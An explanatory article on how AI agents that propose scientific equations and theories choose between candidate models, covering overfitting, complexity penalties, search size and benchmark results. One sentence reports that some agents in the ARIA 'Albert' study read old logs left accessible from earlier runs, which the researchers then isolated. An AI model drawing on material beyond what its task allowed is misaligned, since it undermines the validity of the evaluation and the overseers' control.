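# Model selection for AI agents that generate scientific hypotheses

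## How a hypothesis generator works and why a good fit is not enough

In statistics, model selection means choosing between rival mathematical descriptions of the same data. A chemist does this when comparing two candidate rate laws for one reaction, and a cosmologist does it when deciding whether the density of dark energy stays constant or changes with time. Until recently there were few candidates to compare, because a person had to think of each one, work out what it predicted and fit it. An AI agent built on a large language model can now write a candidate model as a few lines of code, fit it and repeat this thousands of times.

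Programs that look for laws in data are decades old. The BACON programs of Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues rediscovered forms of known scientific laws by checking which ratios, products and differences of the measured quantities stayed constant (King, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Language models added a broad range of scientific ideas to draw on, and researchers adopted them quickly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents, which are language-model systems that read files, write code and run it.

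A hypothesis generator is an AI agent that repeatedly proposes a model, fits it to data, checks its score and proposes another. Each round takes little compute, so the agent can try many formulas. A longer formula usually fits a given dataset better than a shorter one, so an agent that tries enough formulas and keeps the best fit will tend to choose a complicated one even when the process behind the data is simple.

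### Propose, fit, score, revise, report

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for equations in a loop. The language model receives a short description of the problem and its variables, along with a few earlier equations. It writes new equation "skeletons", which are Python functions with a fixed form and blanks for the constants. An ordinary numerical optimiser then fills in the blanks with the values that bring the equation closest to the measurements. The system scores the result by its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and measurement) and stores the equation if it beats the best one so far in its group. The next prompt draws its examples from this store, choosing better-scoring equations more often. At the end, the system reports the equation with the best score.

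That score does not penalize complexity, so a long equation scores higher than a short one if its error is even slightly smaller. Length matters only when the system picks stored equations as examples for the next prompt, where it favors shorter equations among those with the same score.

Other systems run the same loop on different kinds of candidates. In program search, the candidates are whole programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites code to raise a quality score, while a tree search decides which versions to develop further. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to the revision step. The critic agent looks for patterns in human choices that the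 current best model of those choices fails to reproduce, and a second agent writes new models to reproduce those patterns.

Agents that write statistical analyses are the loosest case. A researcher puts data files in a folder and asks, say, how a minimum wage affects employment. As Gunsilius and colleagues describe the workflow, the agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses one estimate to report. The researcher sees that estimate and may never learn how many others the agent produced first.

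All of these systems have a proposer, which generates candidate models, and a selector, which is the rule for choosing among them. In LLM-SR, the language model is the proposer and mean squared error is the selector. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split. A language model suggests equations, and a numerical engine fits them and selects which stay in the pool. An agent that writes statistical analyses usually does both jobs itself, with no written rule for selection. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore treat the agent as a black box that takes in the data, the instructions and some randomness, and returns a chosen analysis.

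Some evidence suggests that language models are better at the first job than the second. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits equation discovery into three decisions (where to search, which equations to generate, which to keep) and tests different ways of dividing them between a language model and numerical procedures. On 74 physics equations, the two most accurate combinations both used a numerical program to generate the equations. Letting the language model choose which equations to keep gave slightly worse results than a fixed numerical rule, and the results varied more from run to run. In a test on seven harder formulas, the language model also chose poorly on a standard oscillator equation, which Xie and colleagues attribute to trouble telling apart candidates with almost identical errors. The experimenters already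 knew the right answers to most of these problems, so the result may not carry over to open questions. Even if it does, how well a numerical rule selects equations depends on how good its score is.

### Likelihood, misfit and noise

A model here is a formula or program that predicts a measurement from its conditions. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. In one model, the drug competes with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, and in another it attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. Each model is an equation with free parameters, such as the maximum reaction rate, whose values come from fitting the equation to data. The two equations may fit the first measurements equally well, and only an experiment with a large amount of the molecule that the enzyme acts on would tell them apart.

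Measurements differ from the prediction even when the model is right, because instruments jitter and samples vary. This combined variation is called noise. Suppose the noise follows the usual bell curve and its typical size, σ, is known. The model then gives every possible measurement a probability, high near the prediction and low far from it. The product of these probabilities for the actual measurements is the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the data. Fitting means choosing the parameter values that maximize the likelihood.

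Likelihoods of large datasets are absurdly small numbers, so statisticians work with logarithms. The misfit is minus twice the log-likelihood of the fitted model, up to a constant, and lower is a closer fit. For bell-curve noise of known size it reduces to a sum that anyone can compute, which Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, write as

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{y_n - f(x_n)}{\sigma_n}\right)^2$$

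where $y_n$ is a measurement and $f(x_n)$ the model's prediction for it. A measurement that misses the prediction by exactly σ adds 1 to the misfit, and one that misses by 2σ adds 4. The true law, with its true parameter values, misses by σ in the root-mean-square sense, so on 1,000 measurements its misfit should come out near 1,000. It will not come out at zero. A model with a misfit of zero has reproduced the noise along with the law.

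A model can easily reproduce the noise in its data. As Desmond points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), a polynomial of degree N−1 passes exactly through any N points, so a polynomial of degree 999 could fit any 1,000 measurements with zero misfit. It would swing wildly between the measured points and predict the next measurement very badly. A model overfits when it fits the chance features of one dataset and so predicts new data worse than its fit suggests.

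### Model A and model B

Suppose an agent has 1,000 measurements with known noise. Model A, the currently accepted law, has 2 free parameters and a misfit of 1,010. After some searching, the agent proposes model B, which has 5 free parameters and a misfit of 998. Should the scientist running the agent replace A with B?

Neither model looks wrong on its own. Andrae and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 measurements, the misfit of the true law varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45 points, and both 1,010 and 998 are well inside that range. The 12-point gap between them is still informative because both misfits come from the same measurements and contain almost the same noise, most of which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A gap of 12 makes the data about 400 times as probable under the fitted B as under the fitted A ($e^{12/2} \approx 403$).

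If model B contains model A, B always fits at least as well as A. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial (five coefficients) contains a straight line (two), because setting the three extra coefficients to zero gives the line. Fitting B means choosing the best of all its parameter settings, and A's best fit is one of those settings. The same is true when cosmologists let one more property of dark energy vary. The standard cosmological model is a special case of the larger one, so, as *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) notes, the misfit can only fall or stay the same. A better fit for B is therefore informative only through the size of the improvement.

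Even if model A is exactly right and model B's extra parameters describe nothing, B will usually fit slightly better. In the simplest case, the true value of some quantity is zero, A fixes it at zero, and B lets it vary. Fitting B sets the value to the average of the N measurements, $\bar{y}$, which noise keeps slightly away from zero. This lowers the misfit by $N\bar{y}^2/\sigma^2$. Because $\bar{y}$ has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, the reduction is the square of a standard normal variable, so one unnecessary parameter lowers the misfit by about one point on average.

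The general result is Wilks's theorem, from 1938. *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (2019) states that when the smaller model is true, and under suitable conditions, the gain follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom. B has three extra parameters, so noise alone would be expected to produce about 3 of its 12 points. If A is true, B would on average predict a fresh set of 1,000 measurements worse than A by about 3 points, because its extra parameters would have been fitted to noise in the original data.

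Nine points remain. If A is true, three parameters with no real effect would still gain 12 points or more in about 1 case in 135. A scientist who had thought of B before seeing the data, and had tested no other hypothesis, could reasonably take it seriously.

But the agent also tried other proposals. If it had tested 100 unrelated extensions of A, each with three useless parameters, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one gained 12 points. Real proposals overlap, so the true chance for 100 of them would be lower, but the two misfits aren't enough to calculate it because it depends on how the agent searched.

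The gain from fitting noise also depends on the kind of parameter. Wilks's theorem requires parameters that can range freely and affect the prediction in separate ways. Some physical models break these conditions, and *Wilks's Theorem, Global Fits, and Neutrino Oscillations* (2022) explains that fitting one is then like checking many independent models and taking the best, so the gain is larger than the theorem predicts. Suppose B's three extra parameters were the height, frequency and phase of a small wave added to A. A thousand evenly spaced measurements contain about 500 separate frequencies. Noise produces a gain of about 2 points at a typical frequency, but the fit picks the best frequency, where the gain is around 13 points. Noise could then account for all of B's advantage, even though B still has five parameters. From here on, B's extra parameters are well-behaved ones, like polynomial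 coefficients, for which 3 points is the right figure.

Scientists argue over gains of this size. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) reports that adding two parameters that let dark energy's behaviour change over time improves the fit to galaxy-clustering and microwave-background data by 3.1 standard deviations. For two extra parameters, that corresponds to a drop in misfit of about 12.5. When supernova data are included, the improvement ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue.

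In *CosmoAgent* (Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues, 2026), eight language models each proposed 1,000 theories of cosmic expansion. The standard cosmology, in which dark energy is constant, had 3 free parameters and a misfit of 1,645.28 on 1,833 data points. All eight searches found a theory that fit better. The search with the best trade-off between fit and parameter count found one with 5 parameters and a misfit of 1,637.95, an improvement of 7.3 for two extra parameters. That theory was an old one, in which the energy of a single field changes slowly.

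Alexander and colleagues then generated one artificial dataset from the standing cosmology, with realistic noise, and searched it with 250 proposals. Their preferred candidate gained 1.3 points over the law that had produced the data. That gain came entirely from fitting noise, and it is about what two unneeded parameters should give. This suggests that the 7.3-point gain is more than ordinary luck, but one artificial dataset cannot show how often a search of 8,000 proposals would gain 7.3 points by chance. Alexander and colleagues do not treat their result as evidence against the standing cosmology.

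A loop like LLM-SR's, which selects on closeness of fit alone, would accept B. It would then accept a model C that added three more parameters to B, and keep accepting larger models, gaining about a point of fit for each useless parameter, until the formula had as many parameters as there were measurements. Fit also gives no basis for choosing between models that behave the same way. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues warn in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) that automated search can turn up distinct programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable.

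So the selector needs a rule for accepting or rejecting B that is based on more than the misfit. The rule could add a penalty for each free parameter, in which case the decision would depend on whether the penalty for three parameters is more or less than 12 points. Or it could be a test on measurements the agent has not used.

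## Whether AI agents propose more than the data require

An agent's theory can end up too complicated for two reasons. The language model may write more into its candidates than the data require, or the search may favor larger candidates because they fit better, regardless of who or what wrote them. Clearer instructions or more training might stop a model from writing too much, but they would not change a score that favors larger candidates.

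### Explaining made-up worlds

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested what language models propose when a longer answer does not improve numerical fit. Each short puzzle in their benchmark, INABHYD, describes a fictional world as a tree of concepts. The concepts have invented names such as "dalpist" and "gergit", so a model cannot rely on what it knows about real animals. The tree states which concepts are kinds of others, which properties each concept has and which individuals belong to it. A program generates a complete tree, hides a few statements from it and lists observations that follow from the hidden statements, about three for each. Given the incomplete tree and the observations, the model must propose hypotheses that explain the observations.

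In the easiest puzzles, the model is told that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists and that all three are rainy. The hidden statement is "dalpists are rainy". In a puzzle with a taller category tree, Amy might be a storpist, where storpists are a kind of gergit and gergits are a kind of dalpist. The model then has to infer that one rule about dalpists still covers everyone.

Sun and Saparov generated 100 puzzles for each setting. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that match the hidden statements exactly, and the generator picks those statements so that they are the simplest explanation. A third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

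$$q = \frac{U / k}{U^* / k^*}$$

Here $k$ is the number of hypotheses the model proposes, and $U$ is the total number of times they appear as steps in the proofs of the observations. The starred letters are the same counts for the hidden statements. A set of hypotheses that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

Suppose the hidden statements are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals, and that each is used three times in the proofs, for an average of 3. A model proposes five hypotheses. Two are correct, that Fae is a tiger and that all mammals are hairy, and each is used three times. But the model replaces the rule about rodents with separate rules for rats (two uses) and squirrels (one use), and adds that all cats are hairy (one use). The five hypotheses average 10/5 = 2 uses, so the quality score, the ratio of the two averages, is 2/3, or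 0.67. The hypotheses still explain every observation, so the answer counts as weakly correct. The score matches human judgment fairly well. In a test on 100 puzzles, three annotators each picked the best of three explanations, and the score matched their majority choice 79% of the time.

On trees of height 1 with a single hidden statement, all models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew. With several hidden statements, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, the models still explained all the observations in at least 20% of puzzles, but their strong accuracy was very low.

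The August 2026 version of the study includes GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Both consistently beat Llama 3 70B, an older open model. Their weak accuracy was often close to perfect on short trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and dropped faster as the trees got taller. So even these models often found an explanation that worked without finding the simplest one.

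At every height, the most common error was an unnecessary hypothesis. In one puzzle, sorples are dropants and dropants are gompers. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. "Every gomper is rainy" explains all three observations, but the model added that every dropant is rainy. Models also reversed rules ("all mammals are cats"), offered an observation as its own explanation, and named things that were not in the puzzle.

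The instructions may account for some of the extra rules. In their printed sample prompts, Sun and Saparov ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations but not for the fewest, so a redundant rule breaks no instruction. Showing the models eight solved puzzles of matching height raised strong accuracy somewhat on trees of heights 3 and 4, while showing them eight easy ones made no significant difference. Further training on solved puzzles (fine-tuning) raised the strong accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by 11.0% at height 1 but only 1.5% at height 4.

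INABHYD has no measurements, noise or free parameters, so a model cannot overfit in it. Its generator always makes the simplest explanation the true one, whereas a real process may well be complicated. Sun and Saparov do not claim that success on their puzzles carries over to real tasks. The extra rules may also be due more to models losing track of a large tree than to a preference for elaborate theories, since each added rule is short.

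### When models propose too little

In other tests, models erred towards simplicity. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough to list every hypothesis consistent with the observations, and measures what share of them a model finds. In the hardest version of one task, the hypotheses were logical expressions that predict an offspring's trait from its parents' traits. Between 96% and 100% of the valid proposals from seven models used three logical operators or fewer, and the models found 0% of the valid expressions with four or five. When Chen and colleagues explicitly asked for expressions of a given length, Grok-4 improved the most, finding 17.2% of the longer ones.

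All these expressions fit the observations equally well, so preferring short ones did not worsen the fit. The preference would be a disadvantage if the true mechanism were one of the longer ones. It also depends on the task. When the hypotheses were diagrams of cause and effect, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of the complex ones.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave agents 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. The agent chose where to release test particles, saw how they moved, and then submitted a law as code with an explanation in words. In one world, each particle carried one of three hidden charges: +1, +3 or −2. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in all ten attempts, each time submitting a law that gave every particle the same charge. In two of those runs, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the charges differed but then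 discarded the idea as overfitting. In another world, with ten invisible sources of force, no run proposed hidden sources. Opus 4.7 once measured accelerations near a source that were 6.7 times larger than its model allowed, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

Wiemann and colleagues used Opus 4.7 itself to sort the failures into categories, so the sorting is rough. Agents could also fit at most five parameters in their final law, which left little room for elaborate ones. Even so, in a world where the force followed different laws at short and long range, a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed a single law for all distances and added a drag force that did not exist.

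The best evidence on newer models and real data comes from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They tested fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 research problems from six disciplines, each with real data and published formulas to beat. They scored each formula's fit on data the agent had not seen and separately scored its scientific validity, for example by checking that a quantity that cannot be negative never goes negative. They also rejected formulas that hid lookup tables or used too many fitted constants. GPT-6 failed this last check on 1 of the 118 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 on 3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the worst result, on 11. Current models therefore rarely pad formulas in these crude ways, at least when the task caps the number of constants and the score comes from new data.

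Subtler additions that the data do not require are harder to catch. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The same benchmark also showed models stopping too early. In a second setting, Huang and colleagues changed published laws, often by adding a term, and let agents run experiments on simulators of the changed versions. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all fourteen models recovered the published formula but none found the full altered one. GPT-6 did best overall, recovering the complete law in 42% of problems.

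### What a long search rewards

Suppose an agent has no preference for simple or complicated theories. It adds 1,000 irrelevant terms, one at a time, to a true law, fits each term's coefficient and reads the score. Each term lowers the misfit by 1 point on average, by fitting noise. The agent then reports the term with the best score.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single useless term gains more than some number of points. The chance that all 1,000 fall short of that number is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This equals one half when $p$ is about 0.0007, and for one useless parameter that corresponds to a gain of about 11.5 points. So half of all such searches would end with a useless term that lowers the misfit by 11.5 points or more. The median gain rises slowly with the number of attempts, but the chance of matching model B's 12-point gain over model A rises fast:

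| Useless one-parameter terms tried | Median gain of the best one | Chance that the best gains 12 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 7.3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 99.5% |

Model B has three extra parameters. If the agent had picked the best three of 1,000 useless terms, noise alone would typically have lowered the misfit by about 30 points, far more than B's 12. This estimate assumes that the terms are independent. Overlap between real proposals makes the reduction smaller, but an agent that reads its scores and revises its proposals can make it larger by concentrating on the noise its last proposal happened to fit.

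Selecting equations only by how closely they fit the data also makes them grow longer. Adding a fitted term never worsens the fit, and removing one almost always worsens it slightly, so selection keeps additions and rejects deletions, whatever the true law is.

Researchers who evolve equations by random variation and selection have long struggled with equations that grow larger than the data require. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) distinguishes introns, which are parts of an equation that do not affect its predictions, from bloat, which is growth in size with no improvement in error. Introns help to explain bloat because most random changes to a working part of an equation ruin its score, while changes to an intron do no harm. Equations with many introns therefore leave more surviving offspring than those with few. There are also far more long equations than short ones.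 Xie and colleagues estimate the number of possible structures at roughly $K^L$, where $K$ is the number of available operators and $L$ is the length. With ten operators, each extra position multiplies the number of structures by ten.

A search loop built around a language model can keep excess terms, even though the model does not vary equations at random. LLM-SR reuses its best equations as examples, so a term that once lowered the error is likely to come back. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) traced LLM-SR's searches and found that they kept physically wrong terms because those terms fitted well, and others that served no purpose. The searches reached a low error and then stalled without finding the right structure. The paper's own system starts from the same language model but trains it during the search, penalizing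 equations that break physical constraints or contain superfluous parts. Those penalties quickly removed the wrong terms, and the system was the only one tested to find the exact equation of one benchmark oscillator.

An error target can also push an agent to propose more than the data require. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) describes an agent whose equations had an error of 15.6%, well above its threshold. The agent was using SINDy, a procedure that fits a large library of candidate terms and keeps only a few. The agent kept enlarging the library by raising the polynomial degree, and tried other settings, until it ran out of steps. Each time it raised the degree, SINDy pruned the extra terms and returned the same equations, a sign that a low degree was enough.

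Language models can also make a search smaller. In one system that Xie and colleagues study, the model restricts which operators a numerical search program may use. Cutting ten operators to five would leave 1/256 as many structures of length eight, so a useless one would have fewer chances to look good. But the search can never find a law that needs an excluded operator. When the restriction depends on the data, Xie and colleagues also count it as part of the search's complexity.

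### Agents in worlds with invented laws

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), a study by the British research funder the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how agents choose among hypotheses when nobody has published the answer. Rowstron and Chadha built an agent named Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world followed about five rules unlike those on Earth. Albert's Theorist proposed several hypotheses with different levels of risk, and its Director chose which to test and when to submit a theory. Some agents read old logs left accessible in early runs, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from one another.

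In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model.

The scoring counted correct rules, with no deduction for wrong ones, and took the best of three runs in each world. Rowstron and Chadha point out that a theory with three true rules and two invented ones can score the same as a theory with only the three true ones. This scoring gives agents no reason to leave out doubtful rules, and it doesn't measure how many false rules they added. Rowstron and Chadha plan to penalize false rules in future versions.

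Their second experiment did penalize excess. The agent had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material using noisy measurements, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. In versions of the agent that could write and run code, GPT-5.4 averaged about 35 experiments per run and Gemini 3.1 about 159. GPT-5.4 mostly ran small scripts to check and adjust its best mixture. The Gemini models often fitted elaborate statistical models and ran large optimizers on them, and these programs frequently exceeded their time or memory limits. Gemini 3.1 produced the best materials on average, before the penalty for its experiments. Overall, more elaborate versions of the agent brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. The excess was in the search method rather than in a theory, but the task and score were the same for all models, so the difference in style came from the models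 themselves.

### Agent or objective

When equations are fitted to noisy data, most of the excess terms result from the objective. The best of 1,000 useless terms improves the fit by about 11.5 points, whether a language model, a random generator or a person wrote them. In the comparison with LLM-SR, penalties removed wrong terms that the same starting model had kept when scored on error alone.

The unnecessary rules in the INABHYD results are harder to attribute to the models, because the sample prompts did not tell them to avoid adding such rules. A designer can state a preference for simpler hypotheses in the prompt. In *LLM-IDEA* (2026), the prompt for an agent that proposes theories includes the line "A less-fit elegant law is preferable to a more-fit ugly one." The same prompt limits how many candidates the agent may consider, which lowers the chance that one fits the data by luck,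 but also the chance that the right law is among them.

An agent's own contribution is clearest when it also has to choose among the hypotheses it generates. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini generate many formulas for each problem and then pick the best from groups of five without seeing any scores. In 60% of cases, another formula in the group was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them. Stronger models may choose better. Within a single run, the average gap in score between the best formula an agent tried and the one it submitted was 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5. Part of any such gap is luck, because the top score among many candidates on one test set is partly due to noise in that set.

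King argues that generating hypotheses should be kept separate from accepting them, because how plausible a hypothesis sounds is only weakly related to whether it is true. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026) built such a system in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*. Its language model proposes equations without direct access to the numerical data, and the system keeps or rejects them using a fixed formula that penalizes every coefficient. In most versions, though, the model receives a summary of the current fits, including patterns in the errors, so later proposals can still adapt to noise. Adding a second language model as a critic produced no more correct equations than simple rule-based feedback did.

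Penalizing complexity also carries a risk when an agent already favors simple theories. Opus 4.7 had evidence for differing charges but dismissed it as overfitting, and a heavier penalty would have made that evidence easier to dismiss.

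## Deciding what the theory is for, and when complexity is warranted

How much complexity to allow depends on what the scientist wants from the theory. Someone forecasting new cases needs accurate predictions and may not care how the model produces them. Someone studying a mechanism needs the parts of the model to correspond to parts of the real process. A doctor may need a model simple enough to use by hand. A laboratory planning its next measurements needs a model that helps identify the most informative ones. These goals can favor different models of the same data.

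On the 1,000 measurements, model A has a root-mean-square error of 1.005σ and model B has one of 0.999σ, a difference of 0.6%. That difference would hardly matter to a forecaster, but the corresponding 12-point gap in misfit is the only evidence a scientist has about whether the effect described by B's three extra parameters exists.

Fit scores can also make an incomplete formula look better than one with the correct structure, as they did in two problems that Huang and colleagues set for GPT-5.5. The first was about the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. GPT-5.5's formula fit better than the reference formula but recovered only the trend in the hidden law. The second was about how a material bends light of different wavelengths. GPT-5.5 recovered the full hidden law, but its formula fit worse than the reference, which can happen when the constants are slightly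 off.

### One motion, two laws

Sometimes no amount of data of one kind can identify the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object circling a centre. The pull could grow in proportion to distance, or it could weaken with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. The circle reveals the strength of the pull at only one distance, where the two laws agree if their constants are suitable. Even an endless recording without noise would fit both equally well. Each law has one free parameter, so a penalty for parameters cannot choose between them either.

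Releasing the object from rest distinguishes the two laws. It reaches the centre in about 18% of the orbital period under the inverse-square law and 25% under the other. Anyone who only wants to predict the orbit can use either law and skip the experiment.

Telling models A and B apart may also require a different kind of measurement. If B is right, a new measurement where the two predictions lie $d$σ apart favors B by $d^2$ points on average. A single measurement at a gap of 3.5σ would therefore favor B by about 12 points, as much as the first 1,000 measurements did.

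### Two forms of parsimony

Scientists often settle such questions with Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than necessary. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) argue that this preference for simple models, or parsimony, is not a universal guide. They treat parsimony as a stand-in for qualities that scientists want, such as accurate prediction, and ask when it is a good one.

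Complex models predict better than simple ones in some fields but not in others. There is little evidence that they beat simple models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend, or how the lives of disadvantaged families will turn out. But very complex models have succeeded in predicting the shapes of proteins where simpler ones had not. Climate scientists get better forecasts by combining dozens of models from different laboratories, even when, as the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) notes, the models contradict one another.

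Part of the disagreement over parsimony arises because the word has two meanings. Parsimony by constraints means that a model can fit few possible data patterns. A model that predicts an untested drug will have no effect is parsimonious in this sense, because almost any other result would count against it. Parsimony by components means that a model has few causes, mechanisms or variables. A grammar that derives all human languages from a handful of rules has fewer components than one with separate rules for each language.

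Theories with more components are usually more flexible. For example, adding an input variable to a regression adds a component, and its adjustable coefficient lets the model fit more patterns. But extra components don't add flexibility when they are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. It has many theoretical components, but it is parsimonious in the sense of being tightly constrained, because it makes extremely precise predictions.

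The opposite case is a model with one parameter that can fit almost anything. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite the curve $\sin(\alpha x)$. With α = 101π, it is positive at $x$ = 0.1, negative at 0.01 and positive at 0.001. Other values of α produce every other pattern of signs at those points, and the same is true for any number of points spaced this way. This curve is simpler than model A by parameter count, but no pattern of signs at such points could count as evidence against it.

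The right complexity penalty for a hypothesis generator depends on whether the goal is to prevent overfitting or to produce explanations people can follow. Overfitting comes from flexibility, so a penalty meant to prevent it should measure how tightly a model constrains the possible data. Counting free parameters does this well for models like A and B but badly for the sine curve. A scientist who wants an understandable explanation may care more about how many components the model has.

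### Wrong simple models

A misspecified model cannot match the process behind the data, whatever its parameter values. More data do not fix this, because they only make the estimates of the wrong model's parameters more precise. Other things being equal, a model that allows fewer patterns is more likely to be misspecified.

A simple model can yield findings that are not in the data. Dubova and colleagues report that simple models of brain recordings can detect oscillations when the activity is only drifting slowly through space and time. They also cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the estimated relationship between price and the minimum age printed on the box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. The simplest of these models is easy to understand, but it can mislead a reader about what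 drives the price.

An extra parameter is warranted when the error it corrects is large enough to detect in the available data. If a simple law is off by 0.1σ at a typical measurement and one more parameter would correct it, adding that parameter reduces the misfit by about 10 points on 1,000 measurements and about 1,000 points on 100,000. A useless parameter reduces it by about 1 point on either. The 9 points of model B's improvement that noise does not explain would correspond to an error in A of about 0.095σ. On 10,000 fresh measurements, a refitted B would improve on A by about 93 points if that error is real and about 3 if it is not.

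A small dataset can justify a simple model of a complicated process. Dubova and colleagues observe that psychologists often fit straight lines, although most of them believe the mind is far more intricate than that. The psychologists' data let them detect only the broad trend.

### Models that people can understand

Dubova and colleagues distinguish understanding how a model works from understanding the world through it. A model with few components is often easier to understand in the first sense. For example, doctors sorting casualties at an accident can use a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, without a computer.

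A model's size doesn't determine how easy it is to understand. A nonlinear formula with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant, but the parameter's value means nothing to a reader. One model of working memory simulates thousands of neurons, yet a neuroscientist can follow it at the level of brain areas. People can also misread a model they think they understand. In one experiment, academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with only one variable and did not notice.

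To understand the world, a scientist needs a model whose parts correspond to something real. Leaving out a variable can break that correspondence, as in the LEGO example, so the scientist may have to accept a model that has more components and is harder to use.

### Choosing the next experiment

A wrong model does further damage when it guides data collection. Dubova and colleagues ran a computer simulation of scientists who improve their models step by step through experiments. Some simulated scientists chose experiments that would distinguish between their current models, or that might confirm or refute them. Others chose at random. In every setting tested, random experiments led to more informative and more predictive models.

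The simulated scientists' models were all misspecified, which probably explains much of the result. An experiment chosen to separate two wrong models may never test the conditions where both fail. In the orbit example, one of the two candidate laws is true, so one targeted release is enough to identify it. An agent cannot know whether any of its candidate models is true, so a sensible plan is to run most experiments where the leading models disagree and a few under randomly chosen conditions.

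The agents in *DiscoverPhysics* that assumed that all particles had the same charge ran the same risk. Any experiment designed only to measure that charge more precisely would have been wasted.

### Double descent

The usual argument for simplicity in prediction is that flexible models fit noise. Dubova and colleagues answer it with an example in which an enormously flexible model predicts well. It comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, who generated noisy points from a cubic, a polynomial of degree 3, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree:

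- At degree 1, the polynomial is a straight line. It cannot bend with the cubic, so it misses many points.
- At degree 3, it has the right shape and predicts new points well.
- At degree 20, it has just enough coefficients to pass through every noisy point. It swings wildly in between, and its predictions are terrible.
- At degree 1,000, it still passes through every point, but between them it stays fairly close to the cubic.

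The prediction error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues also found it in neural networks for image recognition and translation.

When a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are points, only one choice of coefficients fits every point exactly, and that polynomial has to follow the noise. With 1,001 coefficients, infinitely many choices fit exactly, and some give smooth curves. The fitting procedure determines which one is found. Gradient descent, which here starts with every coefficient at zero and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error, ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Restraining a model's parameters is called regularisation, and researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because no one added the restraint deliberately.

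Small coefficients make a smooth curve only if the curve is built from suitable functions. Nakkiran and colleagues used Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which the typical size at degree $n$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{2n+1}$. To contribute as much as the constant term, the degree-10 polynomial needs a coefficient 4.6 times as large, which adds 21 times as much to the sum of squares. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes it, the procedure therefore fits the low degrees first and uses the high ones only for what is left over, which suits data from a cubic.

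A reader of Nakkiran and colleagues' post rescaled the building blocks to equal size and found that the high-degree fit then overfitted badly. They agreed that the choice of scaling matters. When they reran the fit at degree 10,000, the curve was fairly smooth with narrow spikes. It was still better than the degree-20 fit but no longer close to the cubic.

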